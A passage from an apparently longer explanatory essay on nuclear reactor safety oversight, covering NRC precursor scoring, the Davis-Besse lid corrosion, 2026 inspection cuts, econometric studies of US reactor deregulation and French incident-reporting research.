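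The earlier example shows the effect. One generator is out of service and the power fails, so the true chance of a core melt is 0.00015. Assume for simplicity that the plant needs the steam-driven pump only if the second generator fails. The event can then end in four ways, each with its own score:

| What happens after the power fails | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The second generator works | 0.97 | 0.00015 |
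| The generator fails, the pump works | 0.0285 | 0.005 |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 0.00135 | 0.1 |
| Both fail, power does not return in time | 0.00015 | 1 (core damage) |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an average score of 0.00057, nearly four times the true risk. This average counts the same danger more than once, first as something that might have happened and again when part of it did happen.

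Other errors make the total too low. The programme drops everything below its thresholds, can't score a fault that nobody has found, and can't correct a model that omits a hazard. Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the double counting, so the total could be too high or too low.

The scores are more useful for ranking events, which a simple count cannot do. Two losses of off-site power accounted for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors of 2015 to 2024. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total by only about 18%.

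### The Reactor Oversight Process

In April 2000 the NRC replaced its plant rating system, which critics found inconsistent and subjective, with the Reactor Oversight Process, which divides safety and security into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing upsets, keeping safety systems ready, maintaining the barriers around the fuel, and preparing for emergencies. The other three are radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and protection against sabotage.

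The NRC judges each cornerstone by performance indicators and inspection findings. Operators report nearly 20 indicators, such as unplanned power changes and coolant leakage, and inspectors record violations and other failings. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour from green to red, then places each reactor in one of five categories according to the number and seriousness of its results worse than green. Reactors in the first category receive only the baseline inspections that every plant gets. Those in the next three receive progressively more attention, and the NRC shuts down any reactor in the fifth.

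The Union of Concerned Scientists, which sat on a federal panel that evaluated the pilot programme, reviewed the programme's first ten years in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011). On average, 80 reactors were in the first category, 17 in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and none in the fifth. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2006 that the performance indicators were green more than 99% of the time. The ratings therefore depended almost entirely on what inspectors found and how serious the NRC judged those findings to be.

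UCS regarded Palo Verde in Arizona as the system's best result. The owner at first dismissed the plant's poor results as isolated events and statistical anomalies. Worsening ratings brought more inspectors, who found more problems. The owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers, and performance improved.

UCS also suspected that the NRC was adjusting ratings to suit the number of inspectors available. Each of the agency's four regions had five or six reactors outside the first category on average, which UCS took as a sign of limited staff. This is weak evidence, because the regions had broadly similar numbers of reactors. If every region had the same share of reactors outside the first category, the averages would range from about five to seven. UCS had stronger evidence from NRC insiders, who described managers who downgraded a yellow finding to green because no inspectors were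 free for the follow-up, and others who upgraded a green finding to white to justify a closer look. The insiders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check their accounts.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

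The ratings gave no warning of the problem at Davis-Besse, which had received only green results since the Reactor Oversight Process began. According to UCS, the NRC still presented the plant as one of the country's top performers at a public meeting in April 2002, a month after the discovery, because the assessment covered the previous year.

The plant had shown plenty of warning signs, and the NRC knew about many of them. Unidentified coolant leakage had historically been about 0.06 gallons a minute. After a repair in 1999 removed another source of leakage, it remained between 0.15 and 0.25. That was up to four times the plant's normal level but well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so inspectors did not pursue it. Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust. Workers cleaned boric acid from the air coolers 28 times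 between late 1998 and May 2001.

GAO found that the resident inspectors did not realise that boric acid and rust together could mean the lid was corroding. The new oversight process made the signs harder for others to see. From 2000, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, so they no longer mentioned the leakage.

Davis-Besse's good reputation also led the NRC to inspect it less. The agency's own task force found that the regional office had sent its inspectors to plants with known problems, leaving Davis-Besse with significantly fewer inspection hours in 1999 than comparable plants in the region. UCS argued that this created a loop, in which few inspections produced few findings, which then justified fewer inspections.

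The NRC came close to finding the hole earlier. After inspections at another plant revealed dangerous cracks in similar tubes, it asked operators in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant but accepted a compromise date in mid-February, based partly on a risk calculation. GAO's consultants judged that the calculation was flawed and underestimated the risk, but even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

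The precursor programme issued its final score in January 2005, nearly three years after the hole was discovered. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the plant's condition had added 0.006, or about 1 in 170, to the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery. This increase is six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The analysts included two other faults found during the long shutdown. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump that supplies the emergency pumps once their tank runs low, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Inspectors had rated the lid red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. Together, the faults were much worse than their separate ratings indicated, because a burst lid would have caused the kind of accident in which the plant needed the sump.

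For the main accident path, the analysts put the chance of a large leak from the lid during the year at about 0.03, compared with 5 in a million at a plant in normal condition. They put the chance of the sump clogging at 0.2, and the chance of the operators failing to recover if it did at 0.8. The three probabilities multiply to about 0.005, which is most of the total. The figures are uncertain because they depend on expert judgement about how fast the cavity grew and how debris would behave. Under other assumptions about the sump, the result rose above 1 in 100.

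Davis-Besse is evidence against the ratings, but a single miss does not prove them worthless. About 78% of reactors were in the top category at any given time in the first decade, so a useless rating would have had a 78% chance of missing this plant. A rating that caught four out of five dangerous plants would have had a 20% chance of missing it. The miss was therefore about four times as likely with a useless rating as with a good one.

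The precursor programme's score reflected the danger well, including the interaction between the three faults, but only after someone had found them. The programme therefore depends on inspections and operators' own checks to provide warning.

The NRC later trained inspectors to detect corrosion and leakage and changed how it reviews safety culture, the priority a company's staff and managers give to safety. It rejected GAO's recommendation to develop a method for spotting early signs of decline. The agency argued that getting involved in the parts of an operator's work that would reveal such signs amounted to managing the plant. GAO replied that it was asking the NRC to analyse data for changes in performance, without telling operators how to run their plants.

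### The 38% cut in inspection hours

Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to inspect more efficiently. The 2024 ADVANCE Act, meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, required the agency to identify improvements to its inspections. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks (Executive Order 14300). In July 2025, the NRC began inspecting only the minimum number of items its procedures allow, instead of an average number. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the agency's executive director for operations, then proposed a much larger reduction.

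Together with the 2025 changes and a separate proposal on security, King's plan would reduce baseline inspections at a typical plant from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026 and went further than King had asked on engineering inspections. He wanted to replace the existing ones, which averaged 280 hours a year, with an annual inspection of 175 hours. The commission told staff to carry out the 175-hour inspection every three years, which averages 58 hours a year.

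King argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen. Baseline inspections took about 2,165 hours a year per site when the system began and 2,012 under the programme he was revising, a fall of 7%. Over the same 25 years, the annual number of precursors fell by about 60%. Reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half the number in the system's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than green were about 70% less frequent after 2015 than before, and performance indicators worse than green were 86% less frequent. Some reactors closed during this period, but too few to explain the declines.

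In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC said that several inspection areas took a lot of inspectors' time and yielded very few findings or safety benefits. It believed that cutting those inspections would reduce the burden on operators without making oversight less effective.

The figures suggest that American plants became safer. They are weaker evidence that plants will stay safe with fewer inspections, because plants improved while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site. King acknowledged that the trends do not show exactly how many inspection hours the NRC needs. He also attributed much of the fall in serious findings to plant modifications that make a given equipment failure less dangerous. A pump may therefore fail as often as before, but the resulting finding may be given a less serious colour rating.

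Few findings in an area may mean that operators do the work well whether or not anyone checks. Operators may also do it well because they expect an inspector, so fewer visits could let standards slip. Or inspectors may be missing problems, as they did at Davis-Besse. A low count is consistent with all three explanations, and King's staff used findings per inspection hour to help decide what to cut. The staff accepted that inspections have value even when they find nothing, but a count of findings cannot measure that value.

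King's own data show how strongly findings depend on inspection. The number of minor problems NRC inspectors identified reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic curtailed their visits, and rose again as inspections recovered. Problems that came to light by affecting equipment or operations varied much less, so the 2020 low is not good evidence that plants were unusually safe during the pandemic.

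The NRC's best reply is that its case rests mainly on other evidence. King's staff gave minor findings less weight because standards for recording them had changed, and relied more on precursors, shutdowns and serious findings. The number of automatic shutdowns doesn't depend on whether inspectors look for them. The precursor count also depends little on inspections. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, but operators had filed event reports on seven of those eight, so the programme would probably have analysed those seven anyway.

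This answers the objection as far as past improvement is concerned, but it is less reassuring about slow damage that nobody has noticed. A reactor lid can corrode without tripping the reactor, and nobody files an event report until someone finds the corrosion. The NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each plant and continue to cover every area, but Davis-Besse had resident inspectors too, and they saw some of the signs without recognising the danger. King's plan also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the process that made the hole in the Davis-Besse lid. He based that reduction on survey data and the industry's performance.

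### What the 2028 assessment would need

The commission's decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), calls for an assessment of the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028. Staff may restore inspections if they see a "significant decline" in safety performance, but the decision sets no numerical threshold. The commission also suspended a review of the existing engineering inspections and ordered a review of their replacement 24 months after the replacement begins.

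The assessment could not rely on inspection findings. The NRC raised the threshold for recording minor findings when it cut inspection hours, so the number of recorded findings will fall even if plants get worse. The same kind of threshold kept the leak at Davis-Besse out of inspection reports. To compare the periods before and after the change, the NRC would need inspectors to record issues that would have met the old threshold.

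Automatic shutdowns and problems that become apparent without anyone looking for them would be better measures. The assessment should also include the results of routine tests of emergency equipment, with the number of tests as the denominator. Diesel generators would be a good place to start because of their recent record and because plants test them often.

Precursor counts would reliably detect only a large decline in plant safety. If the assessment compared two years under the new programme with the previous decade, which had 74 precursors, it would have a little under a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Analysts would also need to score both periods with the same plant models, so that they did not mistake a change in the models for a change in safety.

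Even good data on these events could come too early to reveal slow damage. FirstEnergy concluded that the tube beside the main cavity had probably leaked for six to eight years before anyone found it. The assessment will come less than three years after the decision. To detect such damage sooner, the NRC could send full inspection teams to a random sample of plants and record what the shorter inspections had missed. It could also keep the old inspection hours at some randomly chosen sites for comparison, since new NRC rules and ageing reactors may also affect safety during those years.

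## Natural experiments in the US reactor fleet

When the NRC assesses its inspection cuts in 2028, it will have to separate their effect from that of other changes at American plants. Economists with this problem look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some plants but not similar ones. One began in the late 1990s, when utilities started selling reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Utilities eventually sold about half the fleet.

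### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group over the same period. Suppose unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year changed as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Unsold reactors | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
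| Difference | | | −0.2 |

The shutdown rate fell by 0.4 at the sold reactors and by 0.2 at the unsold ones, so the estimated effect of the sales is the difference, 0.2. Without a sale, the sold reactors' rate would have been 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the sales lowered it by an estimated 25%.

This is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the sales.

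They also have to decide whether "the same amount" means the same absolute change or the same percentage change. Suppose the unsold reactors had started at 2.0 and fallen to 1.4, with the sold ones unchanged from the table. The unsold reactors' rate would have fallen by 0.6 and the sold reactors' by only 0.4, so the sales would appear to have made safety worse. In percentage terms, the sales would appear to have made safety better, because the rate fell by 40% at the sold reactors and 30% at the unsold ones. The method is most reliable when the two groups start out alike.

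### The sale of half the fleet

For the industry's first four decades, regulated utilities ran American reactors, and most owned only one or two (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2011). State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs, so the utility gained little by running a reactor better. Many states then deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers (Davis and Wolfram, replication data, 2012). An independent producer sells at the market price, so it loses revenue whenever a reactor is shut down.

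According to Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, Davis and Wolfram estimated that sold reactors generated 10% more than unsold ones as a result of the change, mostly because their outages were shorter. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with additional years and found that the result held.

Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management to improve it. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions by comparing sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, half of which had taken place by about 2001. The outcomes were initiating events (unplanned shutdowns or power changes that indicate a malfunction), fires, escalated enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation doses. She controlled for nationwide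 trends and for the plants' technology and size.

All four outcomes improved at the sold reactors relative to the unsold ones. Hausman calls the point estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but says the results held up under several versions of the analysis.

A simplified calculation shows how noisy such estimates are likely to be. Suppose each group has 50 reactors, followed for five years before the sales and eight years after, and each reactor has one unplanned shutdown a year. The four cells of the comparison then contain 250, 400, 250 and 400 events. The standard error of the logarithm of the estimated effect is

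√(1/250 + 1/400 + 1/250 + 1/400) = 0.114

An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For shutdowns, that is a 27% reduction. For an event ten times rarer, as fires might be, it is a 64% reduction. Reactors on one site share staff and managers, so the real precision would be worse.

Hausman's conclusion became firmer over time. In the 2011 version of the paper, she found that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", but by 2014 she wrote that it had improved. The earlier wording seems to fit such imprecise estimates better.

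Her explanation is that shutdowns cost an independent producer far more than a regulated utility, so the new owners improved maintenance and management to avoid them. This is plausible and fits the rise in output, but it also makes shutdowns a weaker proxy for accident risk. An owner that loses money whenever the reactor stops has reason both to prevent faults and to put off stopping when something looks wrong. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to delay the inspection that eventually revealed the hole in the reactor lid, and every day the plant ran without a shutdown made its record look better.

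Worker radiation doses have a similar flaw as a measure of safety. Workers receive most of their dose during outages, when they open and repair equipment near the reactor, so shorter outages can reduce doses without making a core melt less likely.

It is also unclear which part of the sales caused the improvement. The buyers were often large nuclear companies, and by the time Davis and Wolfram wrote, the three largest controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A reactor that was sold therefore gained a profit motive and, in many cases, a more experienced operator at the same time. A government that copied the price reform without the consolidation might not get the same result.

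Hausman acknowledges that the most important risk, a catastrophe, can't be measured directly, and presumes that her four outcomes rise and fall with it. She also warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down unsafe plants, because owners have limited liability and would not pay the full cost of a disaster. An owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, since it would have few future profits to protect.

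### Lei and Tsai's replication

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect of deregulation on initiating events, which they define more narrowly as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009.

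A gap that lasts only two years can look like a general improvement. Suppose sold and unsold reactors each average 0.8 shutdowns a year in six of the eight years after the sales. In the other two years, the unsold reactors average 1.2 and the sold ones 0.6. Over all eight years, the averages are 0.9 for unsold reactors and 0.75 for sold ones, so the sold reactors have 17% fewer shutdowns even though the two groups differed in only two years.

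Leaving out two years also makes an estimate less precise, which alone can make a significant result insignificant. But in the simplified calculation above, dropping two of the eight later years raises the standard error by only 6%, so unless the original result was borderline, the estimate must have shrunk as well.

One defence of the original finding is that new owners need several years to improve a plant, so the benefit would appear late. That could explain why there was no significant effect before 2008. It less easily explains the result of leaving out 2008 and 2009. That test is separate only if the data continue past 2009, and a lasting improvement should still appear in those later years.

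Hausman (2019) answered the criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same volume of the journal. Lei and Tsai's analysis does not cover fires, enforcement or worker doses, so it does not challenge the findings on those outcomes, though fires and enforcement actions are rare enough to be hard to measure. Neither side found that the sales led to more emergency shutdowns, so the new owners probably did not let routine reliability collapse, but the evidence that they made reactors safer is weak.

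### Losses of power from the grid

Deregulation also changed the electricity grid, which supplies the outside power a reactor needs for cooling after it shuts down. In many regions, independent organisations took over the grid and began dispatching power from competing plants over much longer distances. A study of owners' behaviour could miss these changes.

In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai examined reports from 104 reactors between 1990 and 2011. He counted grid faults that shut down a reactor or cut off its outside power, and found that the risk of these faults rose significantly in regions that had set up organised markets. The increase came mainly from disturbances that grid operators had not anticipated; failed equipment and human error on the grid did not account for it. The risk rose most noticeably in summer, when demand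 is highest.

In Hunter's figures, two losses of outside power accounted for most of the total risk from a decade of American accident precursors. A fleet could therefore have fewer shutdowns but a higher risk of a core melt.

Tsai's result is compatible with Hausman's because he compared regions with and without organised markets, while she compared sold and unsold reactors. If a utility kept its reactor in a region that adopted a market, the reactor was exposed to the new grid conditions but still belonged to Hausman's comparison group. Her estimate therefore can't capture a danger that affects sold and unsold reactors equally.

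### Every plant after Three Mile Island

The reactor sales changed the owners' incentives but not the regulator. Researchers need a change in regulation to learn whether regulation itself works, and the largest in the American industry's history followed the accident at Three Mile Island. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently made safety regulation stricter. They cite a fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990.

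David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, looked more closely at 47 plants that were operating before 1976. They divided the plants' histories into 5,349 operating spells, each running from a restart to the next outage. More than 70% of the unplanned outages began with the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the reactor. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

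| Period | Average operating spell | Share of outages that were unplanned | Unplanned outages per year of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26.1 days | 71.6% | 10.0 |
| 1980–1985 | 32.9 days | 67.4% | 7.5 |
| 1986–1991 | 53.3 days | 61.0% | 4.2 |

These rates count only the time when reactors were running. This matters because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that is already off can't have an unplanned outage. But the risk of an unplanned outage also changes while a reactor is running. It is usually high just after a restart, then falls, and rises again if the reactor runs for a long time. It is also higher after a long outage for repairs.

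David and colleagues therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment, provided that the reactor has run without one until then. In simplified notation,

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h₀(t) is the typical pattern of risk after a restart, shared by all plants. α measures how risky a plant was in a given period, and x includes the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Comparing a plant's α before and after the accident shows how its risk changed, with the other factors held constant.

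The simple rates fell by roughly similar amounts after each period, but in the adjusted model most of the decline came after 1985. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most, while most of the others had no significant reduction.

Regression to the mean, in which plants that had an unlucky few years look better afterwards, could explain part of that pattern but is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The average plant had about 30 unplanned outages in the first period, so chance alone would typically move its count by only about 18%.

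A more serious weakness is that the new rules applied to every American plant, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Operators were also gaining experience and installing better equipment, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations at about the same time. The late decline could mean that new training and control rooms took years to have an effect, or that plants were improving for other reasons. Rust and Rothwell acknowledge that experience and technology account for part of the gain.

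Foreign reactors would not make a clean comparison group either, because regulators abroad studied the accident too. The direction of the change also depends on the measure. Rust and Rothwell found that forced outages became less frequent but lasted so much longer that reactors spent a larger share of their time in forced outage. The longer outages may mean that the faults were worse, or that operators and the NRC took more care before restarting.

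### Longer licence reviews

Regulators treated reactors less evenly when they licensed them. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that operating licence reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, and 46 months for those under review at the time of the ruling. Benson then asked whether the reactors that had waited longer ran more safely.

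They had fewer reportable safety events. A review that took 1% longer went with about 0.4% fewer events a month, after Benson allowed for the reactor's age, its technical features, and the economic and political conditions in which it ran. If the relationship holds for large differences, a reactor reviewed for 46 months would have about 27% fewer events than one reviewed for 21:

(46/21)^(−0.4) = 0.73

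Benson says the analysis does not establish cause and effect. Reactors with long reviews may have had newer designs, or owners that became more careful for other reasons. But if the NRC spent longest on the most troubling applications, those reactors would have been worse to begin with, and the analysis would understate the benefit of a long review.

Some evidence suggests that the delays involved real safety work. Benson cites a 1979 study by Cohen, who found that objections about a plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents added about 11 months to hearings for construction permits, with a standard error of 3.5 months. Procedural objections had no significant effect. These results make it more plausible that longer reviews led to safer plants, but they do not show that the extra months were worth their cost.

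### Violations that inspectors miss

Inspectors differ as well as rules. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed more than a thousand NRC inspections to estimate how many violations inspectors had missed. The basic idea is that the number recorded depends on both the plant and the inspector:

expected violations found = violations present × chance of detecting each one

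Suppose one inspector detects 80% of violations and another detects 40%. If the first finds four at plant A and the second finds three at plant B, the best estimates are five violations at plant A and 7.5 at plant B, even though plant B has fewer recorded violations.

To estimate the detection rates, researchers need different inspectors to visit similar plants, or the same plant at different times. If one inspector repeatedly finds half as many violations as a colleague under the same conditions, that inspector probably has a lower detection rate. Such comparisons give only relative detection rates, because violations that every inspector misses are never recorded. Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, which can help because a later inspector may find what an earlier one missed. He used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate the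 rules and to study whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences.

His method would have been useful at Davis-Besse, where inspectors missed the corrosion. But it is less reliable if the NRC doesn't assign inspectors at random. When the best inspectors go to the worst plants, it is difficult to separate the effect of an inspector's skill from the effect of the plant's condition.

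More recent work suggests that the assignments are indeed uneven. According to GAO, the NRC assigns resident inspectors to every plant but runs most of its oversight from its regional offices. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2024) found that plants farther from a regional office had more safety incidents and staff less well trained for emergencies. It attributes part of the difference to the NRC sending less experienced inspectors to distant plants, which led to a decline in emergency training.

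In the summary of their 2025 revision of the paper, Amore and colleagues no longer claim that distant plants have more incidents. They focus instead on inspectors' experience, and estimate that doubling it raises staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This is a more modest claim about safety, because training scores are less directly related to accidents than incidents are.

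The revised paper also makes a bolder claim, that the higher scores correspond to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry. That is nearly $13 million for each of 95 reactors. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns just under $1 million a day, so the saving would equal about 13 days of output per reactor each year.

That is a lot for reactors that are rarely out of service. Benson's 2019 paper puts their average availability at 92% from 2009 to 2018, or about 29 days out of service a year. Refuelling outages averaged 33 days in 2017, or about 22 days a year if reactors refuel every 18 months. That leaves only about a week a year for all other outages. The $1.2 billion looks too large for a gain of 0.3 points, unless much higher prices or some other cost explains it.

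The pattern in the assignments is more convincing than the effect on safety. Distant plants may also struggle to recruit experienced staff, which could lower training scores whoever inspects them. Comparing the same plant under more and less experienced inspectors would give better evidence, because its location would stay the same.

### Why these studies cannot rank regimes

Researchers could study American reactors in this way because there were about a hundred of them, with many owners in many states. Only some states deregulated, and utilities sold their reactors at different times. The NRC also required every operator, old or new, to report the same kinds of event, and published many of the records. Hausman's comparison would have been impossible if reactors had stopped reporting once they were sold. French researchers who use data on automatic shutdowns can't compare owners because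 they have only EDF to study.

The features that make these estimates credible also limit them to one regime. In its simplest form, the model behind a difference-in-differences estimate is

events = plant effect + year effect + (effect of the sale, if sold)

The plant effect accounts for each reactor's lasting characteristics, and the year effect accounts for changes common to the whole fleet. The NRC oversees both sold and unsold reactors. If it regulated much better and all plants improved equally, the year effect would absorb the whole improvement, and the estimated effect of the sales would stay the same. The method can therefore show whether a change of owner helped under the NRC, but not whether the NRC is better than its French counterpart.

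A government also cannot assume that the same reform would work elsewhere. In the 2019 paper, Benson extended Davis and Wolfram's analysis of reliability to nuclear plants in 38 countries. Deregulation was associated with large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest or no improvements in other countries, some of which had deregulated earlier and more thoroughly.

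Benson's comparison of France and the United States shows that a ranking can mislead. A 1993 study by Lester and McCabe found French reactors more reliable than American ones and credited France's standardised designs and single national operator, which made it easier to share lessons between plants. But from 2009 to 2018, French reactors were available 73% of the time, compared with 92% for American ones. France still had standardised designs and a single operator, so those features alone could not guarantee better reliability.

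## Incident reports in France, where one company runs every reactor

Because EDF owns every reactor in France, French researchers can't compare sold reactors with unsold ones, as the American studies did. But EDF's plant managers must report safety events to the regulator, and by 2015 they had filed more than 19,000 reports. The economists Romain Bizet, Petyo Bonev and François Lévêque used these reports to study whether local scrutiny changes managers' behaviour and whether reactors become less safe with age. In both studies, they had to work out whether a plant had many reports because it was dangerous or because its managers were more candid.

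### The regulator, its experts and the local commissions

Until the end of 2024, two public bodies oversaw French nuclear safety. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) set rules, inspected plants and made decisions, while the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical advice. In early 2023 the government, which was planning new reactors, proposed merging them to speed up decisions. IRSN's unions and other opponents feared that experts would lose their independence inside the body that made the decisions. They also valued IRSN's published opinions, which let outsiders see when ASN departed from IRSN's advice. Parliament rejected the merger in 2023 but approved it in 2024, and the new regulator, ASNR, started work in January 2025.

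The merger will be hard to evaluate because it affected every French reactor on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers could still test the opponents' fear by recording how often ASNR publishes its experts' advice before deciding and how often it departs from that advice.

Plant managers keep a file of departures from normal operation. If an event meets one of ten criteria, the manager has two weeks to send the regulator a summary and an analysis of its causes, according to *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017). Inspectors can read the files, but these are too large to read in full, according to an October 2017 revision of the paper. Inspectors can also order a manager to report an omitted event, though the regulator seldom takes EDF to court. Managers reported about 700 events a year across the fleet between 1997 and 2015, or roughly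 one per reactor each month.

Local information commissions also monitor the plants. Some departments (local authorities that help fund the commissions) began setting them up in 1981, after a partial meltdown at Saint-Laurent that was much smaller than the Three Mile Island accident. A 2006 law required one wherever there is a nuclear plant. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, and environmental groups, plant unions and qualified residents share the rest. The members are unpaid and cannot enforce anything. They question the plant's managers two or three times a year, hear about its safety events and inform local people. Commissions with enough money also hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in rivers.

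### Sites, series, ages and years

Researchers can still compare sites, reactor series, ages and years when there is only one operator. During the period of the studies, EDF had 58 reactors at 19 sites. Of these, 34 belonged to the 900-megawatt series, 20 to the 1,300-megawatt series and four to the newest, the 1,450-megawatt series. Comparing sites is worthwhile because EDF leaves many decisions to local managers, including whether to report an event.

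Sites may differ in design, age and climate as well as in management, which complicates comparisons between them. Comparing series also means comparing reactors of different ages, because the series were built one after another. The range of ages is also narrow, because France built its plants over a relatively short period, as ASN noted in its report for 2022.

Differences in reporting make the comparisons harder still. Bizet and colleagues found that the eight reactors overseen by the regulator's Bordeaux office reported significantly fewer events than those overseen from Strasbourg or Caen. Those reactors may be safer, or their managers and inspectors may define an event more narrowly.

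### Separating safety from candour

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = events that happen × share that managers notice × share of those that they report

Suppose 16 events happen at a reactor in a year, and the manager notices 90% of them and reports 90% of those, so the regulator receives about 13 reports. If the manager starts reporting every event they notice, the number rises to 14.4, although the reactor is no less safe. But the number would also rise to 14.4 if the manager's habits stayed the same and the number of events increased to almost 18.

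Bizet and colleagues therefore look separately at perfectly detected events, for which both shares should be 100%. Automatic shutdowns qualify because the grid operator sees at once that the reactor has stopped supplying electricity. The paper also includes unplanned uses of safeguard systems, the emergency equipment that protects the reactor. The case for including these is weaker, because it depends on inspectors looking for them carefully and on assurances from ASN and EDF that managers report them.

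Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, applied this idea to the local commissions. In their model, a manager who notices an event weighs the risk that reporting it will lead the regulator to demand expensive repairs against the risk that hiding it will lead to prosecution or a public scandal. If a commission makes reporting more costly, managers should report less and work harder to prevent events, so automatic shutdowns should fall. If it makes hiding events riskier for managers, they should report a larger share of what they notice.

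A rise in all reports without a rise in automatic shutdowns would therefore suggest that plants were reporting incidents more openly. The study also checked safety using the electricity each reactor lost to unexpected stops and maintenance that overran. This is a poor measure of care, because a careful manager may keep a reactor shut longer to repair it properly.

### Budget errors as an instrument

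The study used each commission's annual budget, which ranged from €4,000 to €198,000, to measure the strength of local monitoring. Simply comparing budgets with reports could mislead, because a commission that suspects a manager of hiding events may ask for more money. Large budgets would then go with few reports even if the money encouraged reporting.

Economists address this problem with an instrumental variable, which changes the budget but has no other connection with the outcome. Bizet and colleagues chose errors in the departments' revenue forecasts. When a department collects more tax than it expected, it tends to spend more, and some of the extra goes to its commission. ASN also matched whatever the department gave. A department learns the size of its error only at the end of the following year, so the study related each year's commission budget to the error two years earlier.

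The calculation then compares reactors in departments that had a windfall with those in departments that did not. If a typical windfall gives a commission an extra €10,000, and the reactors it monitors then report 1.3 more events a year, the estimated effect is 0.13 reports per €1,000. The full analysis does the same with errors of all sizes, while allowing for each reactor's lasting characteristics, nationwide changes from year to year, and the reactor's age, output and maintenance.

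The method works only if windfalls affect reporting solely through the commission's budget. In slides on the study, Bizet and colleagues point out that departments do not finance nuclear plants, and that commissions receive only about 0.01% of departmental spending, so nobody would distort a revenue forecast for their sake. But such a small share means that nearly all of a windfall goes elsewhere. If that money pays for something else that influences the plant, or if the windfall reflects a local boom that influences it, the method will wrongly attribute the effect to the commission.

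### What the extra money bought

The sample covers 236 reactor-years at 50 reactors between 2007 and 2015. The main calculations use the 234 reactor-years from 2008 onwards. The table gives the estimates that allow for lasting differences between reactors.

| Outcome | Average per reactor-year | Estimated effect of an extra €1,000 | Significant at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported events | 12.9 | +0.13 | No, only at 10% |
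| Automatic shutdowns | 0.81 | +0.005 | No |
| Unplanned uses of safeguard systems | 0.21 | −0.028 | Yes |
| Output lost to overrunning maintenance | 4.8% | −0.01 percentage points | No |
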